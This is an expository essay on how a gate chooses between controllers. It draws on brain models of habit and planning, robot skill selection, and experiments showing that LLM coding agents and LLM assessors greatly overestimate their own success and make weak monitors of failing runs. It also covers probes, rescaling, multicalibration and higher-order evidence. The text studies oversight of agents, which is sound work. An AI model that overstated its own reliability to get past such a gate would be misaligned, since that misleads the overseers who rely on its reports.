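Suppose a strategy predicts success 90% of the time, there are two possible outcomes, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. One failure lowers $\lambda$ to 0.64, so the brain keeps the strategy. A second lowers $\lambda$ to 0.26, and the brain drops the strategy. The theory predicts sudden changes of behaviour, which experimenters often see in rodents, monkeys and people.

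Two strategies face three surprising outcomes in a row. The first gave each outcome a probability of 0.1, and the second gave each 0.05. If the strategies start with equal weights, a relative test gives the first a weight of 0.89 because it predicted the outcomes better. An absolute test makes one small change to the mathematics by adding the stand-in as a third candidate, which represents "none of these". If the stand-in gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, the first strategy's weight falls below 0.01.

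In Koechlin's theory, cues can also lower $\lambda$ before anything goes wrong. Instead of using $p$ and $g$, the brain compares how often a cue has appeared under the current strategy with how often it has appeared overall. If blurred images make up 2% of the habit controller's past trips but 20% of all trips, one blurred image lowers $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.47, and the robot switches before the first collision. This works only if some other strategy has encountered blur before. If no strategy has, both frequencies are close to zero and the comparison is nearly meaningless.

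This test needs two changes before a robot can use it. First, a threshold of one half for $\lambda$ makes sense only if wrongly keeping a strategy is about as bad as wrongly dropping it. Outside a school, wrongly keeping it is much worse, so the threshold should be higher. Second, a robot among pedestrians should fall back on stopping or calling the operator. In Koechlin's account, the animal instead falls back on a new strategy, which starts out unreliable but stays in control so that the animal can learn.

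In the scans, Kim and colleagues found that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex followed the higher of the two reliabilities more closely than it followed either system's reliability alone. The brain may therefore have the number needed for an absolute test, in which neither system should act if even the higher reliability is below the threshold. Whether the brain uses the signal this way is unknown.

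### Track records in robots

Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato gave the relative test an influential form in *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control* (2001), a model of how people handle objects with different weights and stiffnesses. Each module in MOSAIC pairs a controller with a predictor of what the arm will do next. If module $i$'s prediction is off by $e_i$, and $\sigma$ sets the size of a normal error, its *responsibility signal* is

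$$r_i = \frac{\exp(-e_i^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-e_j^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

MOSAIC can also adjust these signals in advance using cues such as an object's appearance. The signals determine how much each module contributes to the movement and how much it learns from the result. This resembles a mixture of experts, except that the weights come from how well each module has just predicted the movement.

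The formula can strongly favor one module even when every module is bad. With $\sigma = 1$, errors of 1 and 1.2 give the better module a responsibility of 0.55, while errors of 10 and 10.2 give it 0.88, even though the gap is the same. A designer can guard against this by checking the raw errors before dividing. Blending can also be dangerous on the pavement. If one controller steers left around a post and another steers right, the average goes into the post.

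*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a robot that chose among separately trained strokes using records of their past results. Each stroke had a *skill descriptor*, which recorded how it had performed against different incoming balls, including how often the return landed on the table. For each new ball, the gate, which chose the stroke, looked up how the candidates had done on similar balls, and it adjusted how it weighted them during the match. The robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

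Skill descriptors avoid confusing accurate prediction with good performance, which is easy to do with prediction errors. Prediction errors measure how far to trust a system's forecasts, but a trustworthy forecast can still be a forecast of failure. A system that correctly predicts all its own crashes has a perfect prediction record and is still unsafe to use. This isn't a problem in the brain models, because reliability only decides whose value estimates to use, and those values then decide the action. The delivery robot's gate compares a number with a 90% threshold for success, so the number must come from a record of successes or a trustworthy forecast of success.

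### Willpower as a contest of bids

Some writers have used the same idea to explain why people fail to do what they have decided to do. In *Toward a Bayesian Theory of Willpower* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that three processes submit bids to a part of the brain that selects actions. One favours doing nothing, one favours whatever has been rewarding before, and the third is conscious reasoning about what would be best. Each bid counts as evidence for an action, and dopamine affects its weight. On this view, willpower is the strength of the conscious bid, and stimulant drugs help people work by strengthening that bid. Kaj Sotala, writing on the forum LessWrong, has also described the mind as a set of subsystems with competing bids, so that a conscious plan can lose to a stronger bid from another subsystem.

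The opposing view is that the brain is one serial agent that considers possible actions one at a time, accepting or rejecting each. On this view, what feels like a conflict between parts is a single process that produces different decisions as different considerations come to mind.

The lesion results count against the strongest version of this reply, since damage can remove habit and leave planning, or the reverse. But they show only that the brain stores and computes values in more than one way, not that the systems compete by bidding. A single process could search a few steps ahead and then use a stored habit value for the rest, and Daw and colleagues suggest that the two systems may combine in this way. The evidence for Alexander's three bidders is much weaker than that for habit and planning. An engineer can use a gate with track records whichever side is right, though literal bidders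 that gain from winning would also have an incentive to exaggerate their confidence.

### When the record is out of date or missing

The update rate determines how much of the past a track record reflects. Suppose the gate keeps a running share of the habit controller's successes, which stands at 0.97 when heavy rain cuts the true success rate to 0.70. With an update rate of 0.05, the record takes six stretches on average to fall below the 0.90 threshold, and by then the robot has had about two collisions or stalls. With a rate of 0.3, a single failure takes the record below the threshold. However, a single failure on a dry day also takes it from 0.97 to 0.68, and a good controller loses control until it has four more successes.

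People seem to differ in this rate. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* fitted a version of the 2014 model to 63 people and found that those with more depressive symptoms tended to update the habit system's reliability faster. The researchers interpreted this as unstable arbitration, in which the latest surprise has too much influence. The correlation was modest (0.34) and does not show which causes which.

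The controller that needs four more successes can't get them while the gate keeps it from driving. In the brain models, the planner keeps computing and predicting while habit is in control, so its score can recover. Kim and colleagues point out that this gives up the main benefit of habits, which is that the planner can stop computing. Scoring in the background is also less informative for a robot. While the planner drives, the gate can check the habit controller's predictions about the route the robot takes, but it can't observe what would have happened if the habit controller had steered. To find out, the gate has to let the habit controller drive now and then where a failure does little harm, such as on an empty path.

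A new skill has no record. The designer can give it a low starting score and let it practise while the operator supervises, or build a first record in simulation, though that record will be wrong wherever the simulation is. Even with a long record, the designer still has to decide which past cases are similar enough to the present one to count. For example, the habit controller may have driven ten thousand stretches without ever driving through the courtyard with the new fence.

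## Asking an AI agent how likely it is to succeed

A gate that has no record of similar cases can get an estimate of the subsystem's chance of success from the subsystem itself. This is tempting with agents that run on language models, because people often give them tasks they have never attempted. Suppose a company uses one to fix bugs in its software. For each bug, the gate decides whether to accept the agent's patch (its changes to the code) or hand the bug to an engineer.

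A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Designers can get a confidence figure from it in four main ways:

| Method | What it measures | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated probability | The number the model writes when someone asks for its chance of success | One short reply, or a full review of the work |
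| Output probabilities | How probable the model's own tokens were as it wrote them | Almost nothing, if the model's provider reveals them |
| Agreement among samples | How often repeated attempts reach the same result | Several full attempts instead of one |
| Probe | Whether the model's internal activity looks like its activity in past successes | Almost nothing per task, but it needs access to the model's internals and hundreds of past attempts with known outcomes |

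Output probabilities are easy to misread as the chance of success. An agent can assign near certainty to every token of a patch because the code is routine, even if the patch fixes the wrong thing. It can also split probability between two wordings that would both work.

Researchers have studied stated probabilities the most. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. But fixing a bug, unlike recalling a capital city, takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues extended the question to these longer tasks.

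### Before, during and after the work

The study used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read files but not test results.

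Before the work, the assessor saw only the problem and the existing code. During the work, it judged the agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. In a variant of this last review, the prompt told the assessor to search for bugs before giving a number. The table shows the average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets:

| Model | Actual success rate | Before the work | After the work | After searching for bugs |
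| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The estimates are far too high, and they hardly separate successes from failures. The AUROCs are also imprecise because each model had so few successes. The 95% interval for GPT's review of finished patches runs from 0.46 to 0.70, and Claude's runs from 0.42 to 0.67, so both include 0.5, the value expected by chance.

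Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a gate with a threshold just below 70% would have let most of the failures through. Very low estimates for successful tasks were much rarer, with only 11% below 30%.

The Brier scores, where lower is better, support the same conclusion. An assessor that ignored the task and always gave the model's average success rate would have scored 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Each model's best score across the table's three conditions was higher, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 respectively. A company that counted how often its agent succeeds and used that rate for every task would have had better estimates than any of these assessors gave.

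For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews of the finished patch, even though the assessor had less information. None of these differences is statistically significant, but one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, suggests a possible reason. Before the work, the assessor gave the agent a 45% chance of success, noting that it would have to know the exact name of an option in another program. After seeing a plausible patch, the assessor gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a finished patch makes the assessor focus more on how reasonable it looks and less on how hard the task is.

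### Doubt that carries no information

Average confidence fell during the work, from 67% to 47% for GPT and from 58% to 17% for Claude between the first and last checkpoints. It fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a drop in confidence is a poor reason for the gate to call an engineer. Claude's confidence fell 46 points on successes and 38 points on failures. Only Gemini's AUROC improved during the work, from 0.49 to 0.64.

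The same fall reduced GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.32 to 0.19, because its average estimate moved closer to the true success rate. Its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so a designer who looked only at ECE would wrongly think the assessor had become better at telling which tasks would succeed.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the opposite trend in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. All ten were overconfident, and Anthropic's Sonnet models became more so as they worked. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on those they failed, so their discrimination improved at first. Later, confidence on the failed tasks caught up, and discrimination fell below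 its starting level.

The two experiments used different models and tasks, and they also differed in who gave the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an assessor whose prompt told it to look for signs of confusion, an instruction that could by itself lower the estimates. In both cases, a change in confidence partway through a task is poor evidence for stopping the task unless the designer has checked that confidence changes differently in runs that fail than in runs that succeed.

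### What rescaling can repair

Asking the assessor to search for bugs lowered its confidence, in some cases for good reason. One patch for a library website added a field to a list of data to fetch. In the standard review, the assessor gave the patch an 85% chance of success. When asked to search for bugs, it found that later code would leave the field out anyway and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed. The bug search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the standard review.

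Kaddour and colleagues compared how far confidence fell on patches that worked and patches that failed, to find out whether the prompt improved the assessor's judgement or only lowered its confidence. GPT's confidence fell by nearly the same amount on both, 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on those that failed. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Those two gaps would help a gate tell working patches from failing ones, but with 100 tasks neither is statistically significant.

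A general drop is something the designer can produce without a longer review. *Platt scaling* takes the stated confidence $p$ and replaces it with

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - b\right)}$$

The designer chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit a log of past estimates and outcomes. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = -0.92$, for example, a stated 95% becomes 49%, 73% becomes 35%, and 50% becomes 28%. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's standard reviews, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the bug-hunting prompt lowered it only to 0.30. They do not report testing the rescaling on tasks not used to fit it, so 0.01 is probably optimistic.

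As long as $a$ is positive, rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58. If the assessor's underlying scores follow bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, then at this AUROC and a success rate of 35%, perfect rescaling would put about four-fifths of the estimates between 27% and 44%. Hardly any would reach 50%, and a gate with a threshold of 0.90 would send every bug to the engineer. That is the right decision given the information in the estimates, but the company could have made it without an assessor.

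Better discrimination helps only a little at first. Under the same assumptions, the gate would clear about 4% of the tasks at a threshold of 0.90 if the AUROC were 0.85. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would clear 17%, or about half of those that would succeed.

Weak estimates are more useful when failures do little harm. Suppose a good patch is worth 10, a bad one loses 5 because an engineer catches it quickly, and rejecting the patch is worth 0. The threshold for accepting a patch is then 0.33, in the middle of the rescaled range. Accepting every patch gains 0.25 per task on average. A gate that separates good patches from bad ones as well as GPT's estimates do gains about 0.5, and a perfect gate would gain 3.5.

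A designer with a log good enough for rescaling should choose the signal that ranks best, however inflated it is. Kaddour and colleagues also tried taking the higher of the estimates from before and after the work. For GPT, this had the worst overconfidence of the methods they compared across all models, with an average error of 44 points, but also the best AUROC, at 0.68. (With several methods and only 100 tasks, some of that lead may be luck.)

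### When attempts or models agree

If ten people separately add up a column of figures and get the same total, it is probably right, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Sampling a language model ten times and taking the most common answer relies on the same reasoning. However, *Confident and Wrong* (2026) notes that this kind of voting assumes the samples are independent, and that the assumption fails for agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones. If a bug report points towards the wrong file, most of the ten attempts may open that file first and build on the same error, so their agreement reflects the misleading report.

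Measuring agreement between repeated attempts also takes a lot of running time. One attempt at a SWE-bench Pro task can take about 15 minutes, so ten can take about two and a half hours. The designer also needs a way to decide when two patches count as the same, since they will rarely match line for line. Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, cannot be repeated just to measure agreement.

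Using different models does not guarantee independent errors either. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models predicted the same outcome, pass or fail, for 87% of the tasks before starting work. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. That is lower than any single model's success rate, probably because a shared prediction counted as correct only if it held for all three. A gate that treated unanimous confidence as strong evidence would usually have been wrong. When prompted to look for problems instead, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

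### Learning from failures

An agent could correct its overconfidence by taking its past failures into account. Barkan and colleagues tested this with paid contracts. A model received an offer to write a short program, stated its probability of success, and accepted or declined. Success earned a dollar, failure lost a dollar, and declining earned nothing, so the threshold formula gives a threshold of 0.50. Each trial had nine contracts, and the model could see how its earlier ones had turned out. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them. Accepting all or none would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract offered.

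All the models started out overconfident, and their stated confidence stayed above 50% even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to be more selective, accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. It got no better at telling good contracts from bad ones, but it had at first accepted too many for that ability to matter. GPT-4.1 received the same kind of record but hardly changed its behaviour, and it made a profit of about zero.

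Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, with some aversion to risk. Every contract had a dollar to gain or lose, so this result shows that the models' decisions follow their confidence when the stakes are fixed, but not that they adjust to higher stakes. It therefore doesn't contradict the experiments of Wang and colleagues, in which models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose.

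For the bug-fixing agent, putting past outcomes in the prompt takes little effort and may help, but the effect varies too much between models to rely on. A gate that logs the outcomes and uses them to rescale the agent's estimates does not depend on the model learning from them.

More capable models were not reliably better at predicting whether they would succeed. On 1,140 single-step programming tasks, the more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In the step-by-step experiment, models that used extra reasoning predicted their success no better than models that did not.

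### Newer models

All those models predate spring 2026. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports preliminary tests on four newer agents. The agents tried to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, and estimated their own scores out of 100 on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their estimates had little relation to their actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50.

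Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. It estimated 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. This might reflect better judgement, or the model might habitually give scores in the 80s while doing very good work. On one hard program, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both estimated about 70, when the true scores were 7 and 14.5. These are estimates of quality, not probabilities of success, so they would need further work before a gate could compare them with a threshold.

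An agent can look calibrated even if it makes similar forecasts regardless of the task. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted running times of around an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked good. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, and its forecasts were too long by a factor of four.

Newer models do not yet look like reliable monitors of agents' work either. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tried to detect failing and stalled agent runs. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.57, and none differed reliably from chance. A simple logistic regression reached 0.62 for failures on the same data.

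### Signals from inside the model

Stated confidence may leave out information that the model has already computed. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, looked for it in the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to each token. Their probe works in four steps:

1. At the end of each action, record the activations in the network's last layer.
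2. Average these records over the whole attempt.
3. Compress the average to 64 numbers.
4. Use logistic regression, fitted to past attempts, to turn these into a probability of success, then apply Platt scaling.

They tested the probe on three open models in three settings: typing system commands, querying databases and writing Python functions. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The average output probability had a lower AUROC in all nine combinations of model and setting, ranging from 0.45 to 0.70. A more elaborate method, which tracks how output probabilities change during an attempt, beat the probe in one of them. The probe's calculation takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

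These AUROCs are much higher than those of the stated estimates above, and some are high enough for a gate to be useful. On the database tasks, the largest model succeeded 71% of the time, and the probe's AUROC was 0.84. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a gate with a threshold of 0.90 could clear about three tasks in ten.

This may not carry over to the bug-fixing agent. The models had between 6.7 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, and no attempt lasted more than ten turns. Mammen and colleagues did not compare the probe with stated confidence or with agreement among samples, so the gap above may come partly from the easier tasks. They also trained and tested each probe in the same setting. The probe averages over the whole attempt, so the results only cover judgements of finished work. Mammen and colleagues propose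 running a probe during the work, but they did not measure how accurate it would be halfway through.

The probe may also be partly detecting how long the attempt has lasted. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found that step number and output length alone predicted success with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86 in three text-based environments. Failing agents tend to go on longer. The same 7-billion-parameter agent's stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58, lower than those of its output probabilities. Formatting may partly explain this poor result. In one test on an online-shopping task, the untrained agent gave a properly formatted number only 8% of the time, and missing numbers were counted as 50% confidence.

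Hathidara therefore separates several things that a good AUROC can reflect. The estimate may distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, distinguish attempts that are going well from those that aren't, or just track how far along the attempt is. A gate that decides whether to start a task needs the first of these. Deciding whether to abandon an attempt and try again requires telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which proved harder even after Hathidara had trained the agent's confidence with a scoring rule. Anyone building a gate on activations should first check that the probe beats a step counter.

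### Why a separate assessor can catch errors

People often notice a mistake as soon as they make it. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) explains mathematically when this is possible, and its account also applies to an artificial assessor.

Suppose the delivery robot has to tell whether a building's entrance is on the left or the right. Call the left $-1$ and the right $+1$. Its camera gives a reading $x$, which is the true position plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the robot goes right if $x$ is positive and left if it is negative. In a *first-order* assessment, the robot uses the same reading to judge its choice. If both sides are equally likely beforehand, its confidence is

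$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2|x|/\sigma^2)}$$

The robot's confidence in its choice can never be below 0.5, because any reading that favoured the other side would also have changed the choice. The robot can therefore be unsure, but it can never conclude that it is probably wrong.

A *second-order* assessment combines a separate reading with the choice and knowledge of how reliable such choices are. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, so the robot chooses correctly 84% of the time, or about 5.3 times for each error. The robot goes left, but an assessor with its own equally good camera gets a reading of 1.5, which favours going right by about 20 to 1. If the two cameras' noise is independent, the odds that the robot chose correctly are 5.3 to 20, a confidence of about 21%, so the gate can now stop the robot.

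With independent cameras, this assessor's confidence is below 50% for about 57% of the robot's errors and only 3% of its correct choices. If the noise in the two readings has a correlation of 0.8, the assessor detects about 19% of the errors. If the readings are identical, it detects none, because the assessment is first-order again. The assessor's value therefore depends on both its accuracy and how much its errors differ from the robot's.

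The assessor also needs to know how reliable the robot is. If its own reading is 0, it has no evidence about this choice and should report the robot's average, 84%. Likewise, an assessor that cannot judge a GPT patch should report 35%. Fleming and Daw show that small errors in these background beliefs are enough to cause systematic overconfidence. This is one reason to tell an assessor the agent's track record, or to rescale its estimates afterwards.

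In this theory, the choice is evidence, so a judgement made after it should be better than one made before. In an anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw discuss, people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when they gave it after deciding rather than before. But the coding assessors tended to do worse after seeing the patch, perhaps because it looked plausible and they took that as evidence that it worked.

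Those assessors ran on the same model as the agent, so they probably shared many of its errors. Switching to another model may not be enough. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT assess Gemini's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave them lower scores than its own, averaging 51% instead of 74%. But its AUROC was 0.39, and with so few tasks that is no evidence of better judgement.

Collecting new evidence is a more promising way to detect errors. Fleming and Daw show that even a single system can detect its own mistakes if it keeps collecting information after it has acted. A coding agent can do this by running tests on its patch, which the assessors in the experiment could not do. When rain blurs the delivery robot's camera, a second neural network that reads the same images would repeat most of the habit controller's errors. A laser scanner would be more useful to the gate, even if it were less accurate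 than the camera on a dry day.

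## Deciding whether a confidence estimate is justified

A confidence estimate can match the overall success rate exactly and still be badly wrong about a particular case. Suppose the delivery robot's log covers 1,000 stretches of pavement. The habit controller succeeded on 98% of the 900 routine stretches but on 18% of the 100 novel ones, where it met scaffolding or new fences. It therefore succeeded on 882 + 18 = 900 stretches, so if it always reports 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on this log.

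At the usual stakes, with 5 subtracted for calling the operator, the threshold is 0.85. The 90% estimate is above it, so the gate lets the controller drive every time. Each routine stretch then gains 8 on average and each novel one loses 72, for a total of 7,200 − 7,200 = 0. If the gate had called the operator only for the novel stretches, the total would have been 6,700. The 90% also depends on the mix of cases. In a district where 300 of every thousand stretches are novel, the success rate drops to 74%, even though the controller handles each kind as well as before.

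### Which past cases count

Reporting 98% and 18% separately solves the problem here, but only because the log has two obvious groups. A wet courtyard could be grouped with all courtyards, all wet pavements or only other wet courtyards, and each group may have a different success rate. Choosing among them is the *reference-class problem*. Suppose the habit controller has succeeded in 96% of courtyards and on 70% of wet pavements, and has crossed three wet courtyards without a failure. The narrowest group is most like the present case, but three trips are very little evidence. A common formula for small samples, $(r+1)/(n+2)$ for $r$ successes in $n$ trials, gives an estimate of 80% for wet courtyards. The estimate would exceed 90% only after nine crossings without a failure.

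Weather forecasters have the same difficulty. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), doubted that anyone could pick out a set of days identical in all relevant respects, or that different forecasters would agree on the set.

*Multicalibration* avoids choosing a single group by requiring calibration within many groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that this is possible for any collection of large groups, up to a small error $\alpha$, with a predictor only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. A designer can build one by repeated correction:

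1. Start with any predictor, such as the constant 90%.
2. Find a group, and a predicted value within it, for which the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than $\alpha$.
3. Move those predictions to the observed average, and search again.

Each correction lowers the Brier score by $sg^2$, where $s$ is the corrected cases' share of the log and $g$ is the gap before the correction. For the robot, correcting the routine stretches lowers the score by 0.9 × 0.08², or about 0.006, and correcting the novel ones by 0.1 × 0.72², or about 0.052. Together, they reduce it from 0.090 to 0.032. The score can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop.

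The main limit is that someone has to name the groups. Suppose the habit controller succeeds 80% of the time on dry streets, which are crowded, and in wet courtyards, which are slippery, but 100% of the time on wet streets and in dry courtyards. If each combination makes up a quarter of the log, a constant estimate of 90% is calibrated for streets, courtyards, wet ground and dry ground. It is still 10 points too high for wet courtyards, and the procedure will not correct this unless someone has listed wet courtyards as a group.

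The gate must also identify which group the current case belongs to. A separate estimate for blurred images is useless if nothing on the robot detects blur. "Novel" is an especially poor group because it contains whatever the designer did not foresee, so an 18% success rate among scaffolding and fences is weak evidence of how the robot will do in a flooded underpass.

### A pilot who may be short of oxygen

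Sometimes the evidence is about the estimator rather than the situation. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (Christensen, 2016) gives everyday examples such as too little sleep, alcohol, and emotional ties to other people.

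The standard example comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield, 2015) discusses a version in which a pilot flying to Hawaii wonders whether she has enough fuel. Her evidence is enough to answer the question, and after some calculation she concludes that she has enough fuel. Then ground control warns her that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. People who do such calculations at that altitude reach the right conclusion only 50% of the time.

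Many philosophers think that her confidence should now be 50%. The argument has three premises:

1. Given the warning, the chance that her judgement is correct is 50%, provided she works out this chance without relying on the calculation itself.
2. She must work it out in that way. Schoenfield calls this requirement Independence.
3. Her confidence in her conclusion should equal the chance that her judgement is correct. Schoenfield calls this Bridge.

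Without the second premise, the pilot could reply that she has checked the fuel and there is enough, so she must be in the lucky half. But her only reason for thinking so is the calculation that is in doubt. In a 2010 passage quoted by Schoenfield, Christensen describes setting aside one's original reasons, even when they are in fact conclusive, as "bracketing" them.

The third premise treats a person as a measuring instrument. If a thermometer that is right half the time reads 53 degrees, and we have no other evidence, we should be 50% confident that the temperature is 53 degrees. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether we should treat our own judgements the same way. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, note that White suggests a rule for doing so but does not defend it.

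If the warning itself is doubtful, White's rule uses *expected reliability*, the average of the possible levels of reliability, weighted by their probabilities. If the pilot thinks there is a 40% chance that she has hypoxia, and she would be 50% reliable with it and 99% reliable without it, her confidence should be 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.99, or about 79%. A gate can do the same calculation for a robot whose camera lens may be dirty, even if the habit controller still reports 97%.

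Sliwa and Horowitz also show what goes wrong if people ignore such warnings. Anton, an anaesthetist, calculates that his patient needs dose B. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting mind-altering mushrooms in Anton's breakfast. Doctors who eat them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. Suppose Anton accepts this but stays highly confident in every dose he calculates that day. By evening, he can count all his doses as correct and conclude that the mushrooms did not affect him, without having independently checked any dose.

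If a robot's habit controller steers by a camera and the gate uses the same camera to judge whether a stretch went well, the gate will log a scrape that the camera missed as a success. The log will then appear to confirm the controller's confidence.

### Objections to matching confidence to reliability

Schoenfield objects that the argument doesn't settle which conclusion should receive the 50% or 60% confidence. If it is whichever conclusion the person reached, rationality becomes too easy. Someone with an excellent record of reasoning about coins might watch a coin land heads a hundred times and conclude that tails is due, and her record would justify high confidence in that mistake.

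Sliwa and Horowitz instead assign the number to the answer the evidence actually supports. Suppose Anton's colleague Anna eats the same breakfast, reads the same test results and wrongly chooses dose A. They would say she should be 60% confident in B, because the test results support it. Schoenfield replies that this does not help someone who doubts her ability to read the evidence. It is also hard to see why the 60%, which measures how often Anna's judgements are right, should apply to a dose she did not choose.

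Schoenfield suggests treating the principle as a guide to reasoning, not as a test of whether the resulting belief is rational. A person reaches a judgement and then adjusts her confidence to match her reliability. This suits a gate, which has the controller's answer and track record but usually no independent way to know what the evidence supports. But as the coin example shows, a track record supports confidence only in the controller's answers as a group, so the gate needs other information, such as a second sensor's reading, to find the blunders among them.

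Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, raises a deeper objection. Suppose the pilot's calculation is faultless and the oxygen warning is a mistake. One correct rule tells her to accept what her evidence entails, while another tells her to suspend judgement when she has reason to think her reasoning is impaired. Lasonen-Aarnio considers three ways to deal with the conflict:

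- A single master rule could include every exception. But each version needs another exception for evidence that the person has misapplied that version, and it is doubtful that anyone could state or follow the finished rule.
- Both rules could stand, so that the pilot fails whatever she does. But then neither rule tells her which failure is less serious.
- A ranking could let warnings override calculations. But evidence can also cast doubt on the ranking, so it needs a further rule above it.

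She concludes that a belief can be rational despite strong evidence that it is flawed. But she thinks people who ignore such evidence deserve criticism, because their habits of thought are bad for gaining knowledge. Others disagree with her main conclusion. Skipper's *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* argues that such evidence can defeat rational beliefs without creating dilemmas. Conee's *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* argues that some theories escape her main argument.

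Her concession about habits is enough for designing a gate, because a designer chooses one policy for every flight that gets this warning. If half the pilots are wrong and all of them fly on, half the planes run out of fuel. A pilot who calculated correctly would have been safe, but she had no way to know that her calculation was correct.

### Why a forecaster expects to be calibrated

The pilot's warning came from outside. Dawid proved that a forecaster who relies only on his own probabilities cannot give himself a similar one.

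Dawid's forecaster is a coherent Bayesian, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability and that he updates them on everything he observes. Each day he gives a probability $\hat{Y}_i$ for rain the next day, and then sees the outcome $Y_i$, which is 1 for rain and 0 for none. Someone picks a test set of days by any rule that uses only information available before each outcome, such as "days when he forecast about 30%". As the number of days $k$ in the test set grows, the forecaster assigns probability one to

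$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i) \to 0$$

Based on everything he knows the day before, a forecaster believes that the error in each forecast, $Y_i - \hat{Y}_i$, has an expected value of zero. He therefore expects his errors to cancel out, and he can prove this from his own beliefs whether he is a good forecaster or a terrible one.

Suppose the robot's planner assumes that each stretch has an independent 97% chance of success, and the robot then fails on 30 of the next 100. If that assumption were true, the probability of so many failures would be less than one in a billion trillion. The planner still forecasts a 97% chance of success on the next stretch, because under its assumption the failures can only be bad luck.

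A more flexible model can learn from the failures, but only in ways its assumptions allow. If the planner treats the success rate as unknown, the formula $(r+1)/(n+2)$ lowers its estimate to about 70%. But this model assumes that the order of successes and failures doesn't matter. Suppose a controller succeeds 90% of the time overall, but because rain comes in spells, it succeeds only 50% of the time after a failure and about 94% of the time after a success. The model's estimate will approach 90% for every stretch. An engineer can expose the error by testing only the stretches that follow a failure, which Dawid's rule for choosing test sets permits.

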